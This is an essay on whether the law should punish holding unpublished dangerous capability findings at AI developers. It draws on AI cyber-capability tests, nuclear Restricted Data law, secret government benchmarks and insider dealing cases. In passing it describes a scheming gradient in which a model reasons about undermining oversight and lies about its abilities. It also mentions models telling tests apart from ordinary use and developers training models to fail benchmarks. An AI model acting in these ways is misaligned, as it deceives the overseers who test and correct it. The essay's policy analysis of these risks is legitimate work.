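# Liability for holding unpublished dangerous capability findings at AI developers

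## What a dangerous capability finding is, and what a rule against holding it would do

Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A dangerous capability finding is a result showing that a model can, or nearly can, give such help, and the material behind that result. Developers publish some findings in full, some in part, and many not at all.

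The law usually deals with harmful information when somebody uses it or passes it on. A possession rule makes it an offence, or a civil wrong, merely to hold the information without authority. Parts of counter-terrorism and official secrets law already work this way, and a legislature could write a similar rule for dangerous capability findings. Whether such a rule would help depends a good deal on what a finding consists of and how many people need it to do their jobs.

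### How a finding arises

A test team first needs a task that only a dangerous model could complete. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, the model scored so close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks that staff could learn little from them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team turned instead to zero-days, which are flaws in real software that nobody had discovered before. The model could not have memorised undiscovered flaws, so a success had to reflect real ability.

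The team then has to elicit the ability, because a model does not always show by default what it can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. Eliciting an ability can also require software tools, further training on specialised data, or a version of the model without its usual refusals.

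Carlini and colleagues needed very little setup to find security flaws with Mythos Preview. They put each program and its source code in a container, a computing environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A copy that found something wrote a report with steps to reproduce the bug and a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates the attack). Another copy then checked whether the bug was real and worth attention.

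Runs like these leave logs of the prompts, the finished exploits and many failed attempts. Staff use the logs to write up a result for the managers who decide on release. In one comparison, which used flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The developer then decides how much to publish in the system card, its public safety report on the model, or in a technical post.

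### Four layers, and who holds them

This process produces four layers of material, which differ in how much harm they could do and who needs them.

| Layer | Contents | Usual holders |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The statement that a model can, or nearly can, do a harmful thing, often with a score | Test staff, managers who decide on release, security staff, and the public if the developer publishes it |
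| Test material | Tasks, target systems, questions and marking schemes | Test staff, and outside evaluators or government institutes that write their own tests |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, tools or extra training that bring the ability out | A small group of test staff, and outside evaluators with deep access to the model |
| Hazardous output | What the model produced, such as attack code or a laboratory protocol | Test staff, anyone who can search the logs, contractors who check results, and AI agents with access to internal files |

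AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using files and tools, belong in the last row because they can hold a finding before any person sees it. In the Mythos tests, an agent wrote each exploit, and a second agent reviewed it before human checkers saw the report. A rule about people has to specify who possesses the exploit during that time.

Anthropic published only part of the Mythos finding. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues also outlined the elicitation method, and much of the test material was already public software. The company withheld most of the hazardous output. Over 99% of the flaws had not yet been patched, and a detailed account of an unpatched flaw gives an attacker much of what they need.

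Carlini and colleagues printed SHA-3 hashes in place of the details. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from its hash, but once the document appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each flaw enters a public ledger as a hash and a date. The severity rating is added once the software's maintainers have received a report, and the project name and bug type only when the disclosure window closes.

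On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models. Some of these flaws will turn out to be false alarms. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 and patched 629. The ledger held 7,349 entries, so most candidates did not yet have even a public hash.

Partial publication makes findings hard for outsiders to check. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was in effect asking readers to "trust us". Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could not reconcile the figures in September because the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but anyone could check the two counts. Anthropic later lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates.

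The withheld material has nonetheless reached many outside organisations. The 5,087 flaw reports went to maintainers of 680 open-source projects. Through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for securing critical software, eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations received the model itself and could use it to produce their own exploits. By May, according to the first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), six outside security firms were checking flaws, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model in simulated attacks. Governments can also hold test material that developers never see in full. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order, calls for a classified process to benchmark cyber abilities, and Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*,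 reported that officials would not disclose the resulting framework.

Developers have less direct control over outside evaluators than over any other holders of dangerous capability findings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator allowed to retrain a model and inspect its safeguards would learn how to get around them, and that a leak of this knowledge could help an attacker. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The protections the paper lists include non-disclosure agreements, audit trails recording who opened which file, and least privilege, under which each evaluator sees only what the task requires.

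### The hazards of reporting a result

An information hazard is a risk that comes from people knowing or spreading something true. Shevlane and colleagues applied the idea to model testing in 2023. GPT-4 was then the newest model under test, and most of their examples were hypothetical.

Shevlane and colleagues thought that even a bare result could do harm, since it might encourage a government or a criminal group to invest in a new weapon. They compared this to the 1940s, when, on one view, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. Test datasets are risky because someone could train another model on them. An elicitation method may work on similar models, and they urged most caution where the method had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to produce. The fourth item on their list was a model that a researcher deliberately trains to be dangerous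 in order to study it. They compared this to gain-of-function research, in which experiments give a virus new and possibly more dangerous properties. The table above lists hazardous output instead. Developers guard a trained model as a single large asset, whereas an exploit is a small file that anyone with access to the logs can copy.

Two other risks have less to do with attackers. A developer that learns of a rival's strong result may rush its own release and spend less time on safety. And if a test leaks, developers can train their models to pass it, by accident or on purpose, after which a pass means little. Shevlane and colleagues compared doing this on purpose to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They proposed modest remedies: keeping some tests private, telling other developers only that a model has crossed a high threshold, and withholding the details until deployment.

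The hazard of competition complicates any legal rule because it gives developers a commercial reason to stay silent, which can look much like a safety reason. The same paper also recommends that developers share worrying results with regulators, outside researchers and one another. It focuses on who receives which layer of the findings, and total secrecy would defeat much of the tests' purpose.

### Four kinds of rule

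Suppose a model has written an exploit during a test, and the exploit is in a file on a developer's server. A legislature could attach liability to that file in four ways.

A possession rule makes unauthorised holding itself an offence or civil wrong, so an engineer who keeps a copy of a finding on her own laptop without permission is liable even if she never opens it again. A use rule punishes acting on the information, so the engineer becomes liable when she runs the exploit against a hospital's network. A disclosure rule punishes passing the information to someone not entitled to it, as when an outside evaluator emails the file to a friend. A duty triggered by possession leaves the holding lawful but requires the holder to do something. For example, a manager who receives the file might have to store it on a secure system and tell a regulator within a fixed time.

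These rules can overlap, and a single statute may contain all of them. They differ most in what must happen before a prosecutor can bring a case. Under a use or disclosure rule, the holder must have used or disclosed the file. Under a duty triggered by possession, the holder must have failed to do what the duty requires. Under a possession rule, holding the file without authority is enough, provided the holder had any knowledge or intent the statute requires.

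### The case for a possession rule

The main argument for a possession rule is timing. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Material like that needs little further preparation, so its holder may be able to do damage within hours. A rule against use is of little help in that time, but a possession rule would let the police seize the file and arrest its holder before the target network was damaged.

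Criminal law already covers some preparation through attempt and conspiracy, but a prosecutor must then prove what the person meant to do. That is hard when the evidence is a file, because the same folder of exploits could belong to a spy or to a researcher who took work home, and a spy has good reason to claim to be a researcher. If the offence were holding a finding without authority, the prosecutor would not have to prove intent. The rule would also bind people who never signed a non-disclosure agreement, such as thieves.

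A court can also order someone to return a document, but it cannot make readers forget what it said. For software flaws, the damage is limited because a widely used patch removes most of an exploit's value. There is no such limit for an elicitation method that works on many models or a protocol for a biological weapon. This argument also supports a strict disclosure rule, but a possession rule adds the chance to recover a stray copy before it is passed on. That advantage is largest for methods and outputs, and close to nil for a headline result that the developer has already put in a press release.

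### The worry about the people who look

Anyone who discovers a dangerous capability holds the finding at least briefly, usually before anyone has decided who may have it. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for that purpose, and Anthropic staff discovered it by testing. Under a badly drafted possession rule, a tester who came across an unexpected ability outside her assigned task would hold unauthorised information as soon as she read the output, so the cautious choice would be to close the window and tell nobody.

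Developers would be similarly tempted to run fewer tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, so in many places a company that fears a finding could expose its staff to liability can test less. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Without those tests, they would not have had that reason to act. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing was becoming harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected even when people test for them.

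Outside evaluators and maintainers have even less protection. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and argue that wider access would catch dangers that short tests miss. Personal criminal liability would give evaluators a reason to ask for less material and developers a reason to offer less. The maintainers of those 680 projects, many of them volunteers, would each need authority to read a report about their own software. An employee who believes that a published summary understates a danger can hardly show this without the records, so how any such rule treats reporting is a very important part of its design.

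Both arguments can stand, because the case for the rule rests on outsiders and on copies kept where they don't belong, while the worry is about people who encounter the material through their work. A rule could in principle separate the two groups by giving people in the second group clear authority in advance, but that is difficult when nobody expected the finding.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a developer with 4,000 staff discovers that an unreleased model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. Thirty people know the method for eliciting this ability. Four hundred have read an internal summary that gives the result but not the method. Fifteen hundred can search the test logs, which contain the prompts and working exploits in plain text, and some of them run AI agents that can search the same logs. Twelve outside evaluators hold extracts under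 contract, and the developer has published nothing.

The staff groups overlap, and their sizes do not reflect the sensitivity of the material each can reach. The 1,500 people with log access, more than a third of the company, could each reconstruct the method in an afternoon, though most of them may never have opened the files. The developer regards the method as its closest secret and would say that 30 people have it. The 400 readers of the summary hold only the headline result, but they have read it. The 12 evaluators have less material than the test staff, but they keep it on machines the developer does not control.

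## Defining which findings the rule covers

Before a possession rule could apply at that developer, an engineer there would need a way to tell which of her files it covered. A legislature can define what the rule covers in three ways. It can control all information about a named subject from the moment the information exists, whoever created it, an approach known as "born secret" or "born classified". It can let an official designate particular information. Or it can control whatever carries a marking that the holder can see. United States nuclear law is the main example of control by subject, with an eighty-year record.

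### Secret from creation

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was more liberal than the final law. It left basic science free and let officials restrict only "related technical information". According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the draft treated achievable results as science and the techniques for achieving them as technical information. This distinction is close to the one between a headline result and an elicitation method. Congress abandoned it. Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the line proved difficult to draw, and that news of Soviet spying in early 1946 reinforced worries about weak controls.

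The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data. Since 1954 the definition has covered "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

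Quist says two features are unique to Restricted Data. Information that fits the definition belongs to the category from the start, without an official having to decide that it does. The information also does not have to be owned or controlled by the government. A private researcher working alone can create Restricted Data, and Quist suggests the researcher might then lack the clearance to keep it.

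Department of Energy witnesses told the House committee that no statute prohibited merely possessing Restricted Data. Nor could officials require private citizens who thought they held some to submit it for clearance. The Atomic Energy Act's offences concern communicating the data, tampering with it, or acquiring it for a harmful purpose. A legislature that copied the Act's definition of Restricted Data into a possession offence would therefore restrict AI findings more tightly than Congress restricted information about the hydrogen bomb.

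Information stops being Restricted Data when officials declassify it. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires them to release what they can publish without "undue risk" to the common defence and security, and to keep the rest under continuous review. The 1946 test was stricter because it ruled out any publication that would adversely affect security. Reversing a release is difficult. Quist reports that some declassifications between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. As late as 2011, the Department of Energy could not restore weapon design information to the Restricted Data category once that information had moved to a less strict one. The department asked Congress for that power, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted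 Data”*, and Congress amended the relevant provisions in 2013.

A broad definition also creates a lot of work. When the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that first administered the Act, took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947, it had hundreds of thousands of documents to review. It released no substantial number of them for more than a year. In August 1948 it declassified mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology, but it kept back anything involving fission, weapons or elements above atomic number 90, so unclassified work on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained impossible.

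Critics told Congress in the 1950s that the definition was holding back research. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, said in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was open, so outsiders did not dare publish an original thought. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a committee of New York lawyers, had proposed in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" unless it fell into a narrow category, such as weapons, or the Commission had found a positive reason to withhold it. The Commission's general manager, K. E. Fields, replied to similar criticism in 1956 that once it had opened an area, new work there was unclassified from the start. That is a fair answer where the open areas are stable and well known, but it would help AI researchers less, because an ability that was harmless in one model may be dangerous in the next.

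### Private research under the Act

It was uncertain from the start whether "all data" included the work of people with no connection to the government. In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had meant to include it. He suggested adding a few words about the source of the information to remove the doubt, but Congress took no action.

The question became practical in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate the isotope used in bombs. Officials feared that centrifuges would make possible cheap enrichment plants small enough to hide. In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission extended its permit rules to centrifuge companies, including those that did not want government data. Its staff then drafted another regulation, Part 26, which would require a permit to pass on privately generated Restricted Data.

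Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, objected in 1965 that Congress would have stated such a drastic power expressly if it had meant to grant it. The Commission's own lawyer conceded that the argument had "substantial merit", though he thought Barrett had ignored the fears of 1945 and 1946. The Department of Justice eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal sanctions. The New York City Bar Association then argued that the statute did not address private data and that the regulation would violate free speech. After several more drafts, the Commission put Part 26 aside in 1969 and never issued it.

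The Commission stopped the private centrifuge research anyway. Quist records that in the mid-to-late 1960s it asked four companies to which it had earlier given permits to discontinue the work, and all four complied. In other cases it used no-fund contracts, under which the government paid nothing and the company accepted secrecy terms. The centrifuge companies already dealt with the Commission, so their compliance is weak evidence that the definition could have bound someone who had no dealings with it.

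The other well-documented case is SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers. Under rules the Department of Energy issued in 1998, privately generated information became classified as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally determined in writing that it was. The Secretary first did this on 26 June 2001, for certain information about SILEX. That information had in theory been Restricted Data since it was conceived, but the department had added this step for private work, presumably because automatic control is very hard to apply to people who have never seen a classification guide.

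The House committee looked into this in 1980 but did not reach a conclusion. It held hearings and commissioned a history of the born secret idea from Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian. It then withheld its findings on Restricted Data because it had not yet received documents from the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had tried to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The report's formal findings deal with secrecy orders on patents and with academic cryptography. Its discussion of nuclear data says the inquiry had cast doubt on the "fitness and fairness" of classification practices, but anyone who cites the report as a verdict for or against born secret overstates it.

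### Could an AI model already be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. If a model produces instructions for building a nuclear bomb, those instructions may be Restricted Data even if the model assembled them entirely from public sources. They draw on the *Progressive* case, where the court granted a preliminary injunction against publication even though the author had worked from public material.

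They extend the argument to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and filters on its output are easy to remove. If users can retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, all or part of its weights may have been Restricted Data from the moment of training. A developer that keeps its weights private can filter what the model tells users, so perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

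The wording of the definition supports them, since "all data" makes no exception for data produced by a machine. But Barrett's objection applies here too, as Congress could hardly have intended in 1954 to regulate neural networks. The distinction between open and closed weights is also hard to comply with. If the status of the weights depends on whether a filter works, a new way around the filter could turn a lawful file into a secret one without any change to the file. The argument is also limited to nuclear information, because no equivalent statute covers findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

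A tester who got a bomb design out of a model would have Restricted Data on her screen. Going by what the Department of Energy said in 1980, having it there would not be an offence, but she could be at risk if she emailed it to a colleague. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance on such tests, particularly for smaller developers without informal contacts with officials.

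Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether governments should try to control information at all. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. If ordinary people can use a model to do the same, Zhang and Henderson suggest, governments might do better to focus on later steps. Nuclear policy has been moving that way for decades. The House committee observed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in effect treated atomic know-how as public and tried to control the materials instead. This works for bombs because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make. It works less well for exploits, which need only a computer and a target, although patching the target is a later step of a kind. Their argument against secrecy is therefore stronger for nuclear findings than for cyber ones.

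### Designation and the secret benchmark

Under a designation system, information is secret only once an official designates it as secret. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 White House order behind the classified cyber benchmark, applies this idea to models. It provides for designating certain systems as "covered frontier models" under the testing framework that officials have kept confidential.

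Designating a model is separate from classifying what its developer knows about it. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide to classify the information, and Quist's contrast with Restricted Data implies that the government must also own or control it. Under President Carter's 1978 order on classification, officials could classify the results of private research only if the results drew on classified information the researcher had been given, or if the government acquired a proprietary interest in them. Later orders have replaced Carter's, but on the same principle, the results a developer got from its own tasks would probably stay unclassified after designation. A company report that quoted tasks from the classified benchmark would probably be classified.

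Results that a developer gives to the government are a harder case. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue that officials could classify many of them, because the current classification order covers the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. The developer might then have the results in an ordinary company file while the government's copy was classified.

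There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them so that it avoids designation, or to pass them so that it can advertise the score. An attacker could learn from the tasks what American officials fear most. Classification also protects the material from freedom of information requests.

The objections are stronger when the procedure is secret as well as the tasks. A developer cannot predict whether its next model will qualify, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike. The House committee found a similar problem when the National Security Agency was asking academics to submit cryptography papers before publication. The committee described the agency's message as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why", and recommended changing the policy before the agency exhausted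 the academics' goodwill. Academics could ignore that request, but if a prison sentence depended on a designation, the holder would have to know that the designation existed and roughly what it covered. A confidential framework therefore could not support a possession offence by itself.

Telling people which models are designated also carries a risk, because the fact of secrecy is informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb. A public list of designated models would likewise reveal the main finding about each model, even if the details stayed secret, and so confirm to foreign intelligence services which systems were worth stealing.

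### Markings, and how close an ability is to danger

A visible marking gives the fairest warning, since the holder needs no knowledge of nuclear physics or computer security to read it. But someone has to apply it correctly and remove it in time, and people also copy information without copying the marking. The House committee found that in 1980 the Patent Office was still sending inventors a form citing a 1953 classification order that President Nixon had revoked in 1972. The office would try to verify that whoever marked an application had the authority to do so, but not that the marking was justified.

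Pistillo and Stix, of the evaluator Apollo Research, propose a way to decide how strict the marking should be. They write about what developers should tell government AI safety institutes before releasing a model. They break each dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills that it requires. For example, a thief must be able to pick locks to empty a vault, and must be able to hold the tools to pick locks. The skills lie in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

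Their worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. In the lightest zone, the model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further along, it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight, then lie about its abilities, and finally do so under strong oversight. Developers would report each step when they first found it, and the institute would protect the reports more strictly as the steps approached the red line. Protection could rise from a "controlled" marking on unclassified material to formal classification, with access limited to named people if necessary.

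This is a sensible guide for storing reports, partly because it applies before anyone has found a fully dangerous model, but it would be a poor test for criminal liability. The lighter zones for cyberattack would include general coding skills that developers advertise on launch day. Pistillo and Stix would protect such information lightly, but even a minor possession offence could criminalise ordinary product knowledge.

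The zones also measure only how dangerous the model is, and a file can be much more or less harmful than the model it describes. For example, a sentence announcing that a model has crossed the red line belongs in the top zone but gives an attacker very little. A prompting technique discovered on a weaker model belongs in a lower zone, even though it may work on next year's stronger one. A definition therefore needs to include both how close the ability is to severe harm and which layer of the finding the file contains.

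### A draft definition

The draft below covers only findings from tests of the most capable models. The findings must show that a model gives substantial help, beyond what public sources offer, with one of two harms: a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon capable of mass casualties, or a break-in to well-defended computer networks. Within those limits, the draft controls the four layers in different ways.

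| Layer | What the draft covers | When control begins | When control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous output | Working attack code, or a protocol complete enough to follow | On creation | When a reviewer finds it harmless, when most users have installed a patch, or on lawful publication |
| Elicitation method | Prompts, tools or training that bring the ability out, in any form, including notes | When the test team marks it provisionally; an official must confirm within 30 days | When the official withdraws the designation, or on lawful publication |
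| Test material | Unpublished tasks and answers | When the owner marks it | When the owner removes the marking or publishes |
| Headline result | Nothing | Never | Not applicable |

Control from the moment of creation seems justified only for hazardous output. An exploit can be used before an official could designate it, and a trained tester can usually recognise working attack code. This test is narrower than "all data" because it would exclude failed attempts and general discussions of network security.

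The provisional marking for methods has a precedent from before the Manhattan Project. In August 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a group of civilian scientists advising the military, let the originators of information classify it provisionally and left the final decision to the committee's secretary. This allowed the people who understood the work to protect it immediately. A separate final decision is important for AI because the test team works for a company with commercial reasons for secrecy. A deadline for confirmation would stop a developer from making its whole research programme a state secret just by marking it.

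Leaving the headline result out of the rule is the most debatable choice. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a bare result can encourage others to build the same thing. A stronger example than theirs dates from 1940, when American scientists withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American measurement might have corrected their error.

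That number was valuable because it revealed a method, as some AI results do. If a table shows that a model's success rate rises from 2% to 70% when it gets a particular tool, it also shows how to raise the rate, so the draft should treat the table as a method. Controlling ordinary scores, which don't reveal a method, would make it an offence for employees to know how dangerous their own product was, and contracts can already keep those scores confidential until release.

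### Applying the draft to the invented case

Suppose first that the legislature had copied the Atomic Energy Act and controlled "all data concerning the ability of an AI model to break into computer networks". The 400 readers of the internal summary would all hold controlled information, as would anyone who had seen the model's scores on an ordinary coding benchmark, since coding skill concerns the ability to write attacks. At a company of 4,000, that could be nearly everyone. The rule would also cover already published scores for older models, unless the statute exempted public information.

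Under the layered draft, the 400 people hold nothing that the rule covers unless the summary reveals the method. The rule covers the 30 people who know the elicitation method once the test team marks the method. The 12 outside evaluators would need markings on each extract, because they could not tell from a general notice that "the finding" is controlled whether a particular spreadsheet was test material or a harmless list of scores.

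The logs are the hardest part. The draft controls the exploits in them from creation, and the prompts are the method in another form, so controlled material sits in a store that 1,500 people can search. Marking the entire store would be quick, but it would also bring thousands of failed attempts under the rule. The House committee's report includes a cautionary example from the 1960s, when the American military classified a type of radar-absorbing tile and the scrap from it. By June 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of scrap awaiting destruction. The Air Force faced a disposal bill of around $650,000 across various sites, and declassified the tiles that September. A developer would do better to separate the exploits and prompts from the rest, though somebody would have to read the logs to do it.

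A rule can also cover too little. Suppose one of the 30 writes two lines in a notebook about the order in which to give the model its tools. The page is unstamped and copies nothing from a company file, so a rule about marked documents would miss it, although those two lines may be more useful to an attacker than the rest of the archive. The draft covers them because it controls the method in any form, but she still has to recognise that her shorthand expresses the designated method. Nuclear agencies help people make such judgments with classification guides that list the controlled topics. Here, a guide precise enough to settle the question would reveal the method, so only the 30 could read it. Everyone else would have a vaguer version, which would make their mistakes more excusable.

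The draft has one deliberate gap. If a colleague outside the 30 accidentally discovers a different method, her notes are uncontrolled until the test team marks them, so she could lawfully take them home before then. A "born secret" rule would close the gap, but it could make her liable for the discovery itself.

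## Possession or use: what insider dealing law shows

After a legislature decides which findings to control, it has to choose the act that makes a holder liable. The longest-running argument among courts and regulators about possession and use is in insider dealing law. Insider dealing, which Americans call insider trading, means buying or selling shares or similar investments with the help of important information the public does not have.

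The argument has lasted partly because executives often have ordinary reasons to sell their company's shares, and nearly always know something about the company that buyers do not. They often own a lot of shares and may sell some to pay a tax bill or buy a house. A sale leaves a record of its date and price, but usually no reliable record of the reason for it.

In the United States, a vague statute has also kept the question open. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans any "manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with a trade but does not define insider trading. *Duty Bound* (Sack and Ronald, 2024) describes how judges developed the offence themselves. In *Chiarella* (1980), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a financial printer's employee who had learned of a takeover from the proofs and bought shares in the target. He owed the target's shareholders no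 duty, and the Court refused to bar people from trading merely because they knew more than the other side.

In *O'Hagan* (1997) the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a lawyer who had bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. He owed no duty to that company, but he had breached his duty to his firm and its client. This basis for liability, called the misappropriation theory, extends the law to employees and contractors who trade in another company's shares. An American case under section 10(b) therefore requires a breach of duty as well as a trade. The trade must also be "on the basis of" the information, and courts disagree about what that phrase requires.

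### Three American appeal courts

Victor Teicher ran an investment firm that traded shares of companies facing takeovers. From December 1985 to March 1986, a junior lawyer at the firm Paul, Weiss regularly passed him news of clients' plans. On 21 February 1986 the lawyer told him that a client was about to bid for Avondale Mills. Teicher ordered 20,000 Avondale shares that day but could buy only 3,500. He bought more the next week and made about $37,000 when the client announced its bid.

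Teicher argued on appeal that public information had drawn him to the shares, and that the judge had wrongly let the jury convict him for "mere possession" of the tips. The Second Circuit affirmed his convictions in *U.S. v. Teicher* (1993). Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, read the decision as holding that the government need only prove "knowing possession" at the time of the trade. The judges reasoned that information, unlike a loaded weapon, cannot lie idle in a person's brain. Another appeal court later called this part of the judgment dictum, meaning that it was not needed to decide the case.

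The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in *SEC v. Adler* (1998), a civil case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. Harvey Pegram was a founder and director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. On 14 September 1989 he attended a board meeting at which, according to the SEC, the chief executive warned that the company might lose its largest customer. Pegram sold 20,000 shares between 19 and 26 September. The company announced the fall in orders on 6 October, and the share price dropped from $3.63 to $2.63 within two trading days. The SEC calculated that Pegram had avoided $17,625 in losses.

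Pegram replied that he had planned the sale before the meeting, to buy a truck for his son's business. His stockbroker confirmed that they had discussed selling 20,000 shares on 1 September, and the company's general counsel had first approved a sale in August. Pegram kept nearly 850,000 shares. The SEC argued that none of this mattered if he knew the bad news when he sold.

The court required proof that Pegram had used the information, but made this easier to prove. When an insider trades while holding inside information, "a strong inference arises" that the insider used it, which the insider can rebut with evidence that the information did not cause the trade. The court reversed the judgment Pegram had won without a trial, so his story about the truck still had to be tested as a possible defence.

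Five months later the Ninth Circuit applied the use test to a criminal prosecution in *United States v. Smith*. It refused to adopt the inference from *Adler* because, as Axelrod and Engelmyer explain, presumptions of fact are prohibited in American criminal cases. Under *Smith*, a prosecutor can still point to the size or timing of a trade, but has to persuade the jury that the information played a part in it.

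### Awareness, trading plans and takeovers

The SEC tried to settle the matter in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1. Under the rule, a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the person "was aware of" the information when making the trade, which is close to the *Teicher* standard. The SEC also added a defence for people like Pegram. An insider who adopts a written trading plan in good faith, before learning anything important, can let the plan run even if they later learn bad news.

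The rule did not end the disagreement. The Eighth Circuit in 2008 and the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 still required proof of use, and neither decision relied on the SEC's definition. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. In 2024 it abandoned the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which Axelrod and Engelmyer think may encourage more judges to require proof of use.

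Rule 14e-3, which the SEC adopted in 1980, is a stricter rule for tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Once the bidder has taken substantial steps towards an offer, a person who possesses important information about it may not trade in the target's shares if they know or have reason to know that the information is not public and came from the bidder, the target or someone working for them. The prosecution does not have to prove a breach of duty. Two of Teicher's convictions were under this rule. It is the closest American insider trading law comes to a possession rule, but it still requires a trade.

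### The European presumption

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 forbids insider dealing, which occurs when a person "possesses inside information and uses that information" to trade in investments it relates to. Sack and Ronald note that the Regulation, unlike American law, does not require a breach of duty. It covers anyone who got the information through a job, and anyone else who knows or ought to know that it is inside information. The information must be precise, unpublished and likely to move the price significantly.

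On its face, "possesses and uses" requires proof of both. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already addressed the difficulty of proving use in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), under the directive that the Regulation replaced. Spector, a Belgian company, had bought its own shares for a staff option scheme shortly before publishing news that raised the price. The Court held that when an insider with inside information trades in the shares concerned, a regulator may presume that the insider used it, but the insider has the right to rebut the presumption.

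*Spector* and *Adler* begin with similar reasoning, but the European judges were more willing to apply it to punishment. They decided that a rebuttable presumption respected the presumption of innocence, whereas the judges in *Smith* would not allow even an inference in a criminal trial. A legislature that wants to borrow the European approach would therefore have to check whether its courts permit it in criminal cases or only in regulatory ones.

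The Regulation also protects some trades, including those made in good faith to meet an obligation that has fallen due, if the obligation arose before the person had the information. But it treats cancelling or changing an earlier order because of inside information as insider dealing, even though a person who cancels an order has not bought or sold anything.

### What possession takes out of the case

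None of these rules punishes anyone for holding information. A director can know for months that a company is failing and commit no offence, as long as she neither trades nor tips anyone off. Possession matters once she trades, because it removes the need to prove why she traded.

Pegram's later dealings show how much this can reduce the proof required. On 15 November 1992, directors of Comptronix learned of a suspected accounting fraud. Pegram, who had left the company by then, telephoned one of them, Richard Adler, in Taiwan the next morning. The call lasted 72 seconds. Two minutes after placing it, Pegram called his wife, and about twelve minutes later she telephoned their broker to sell 50,000 shares. The couple sold 150,000 shares in all before the fraud became public, and the SEC put their avoided losses at $2,315,375.

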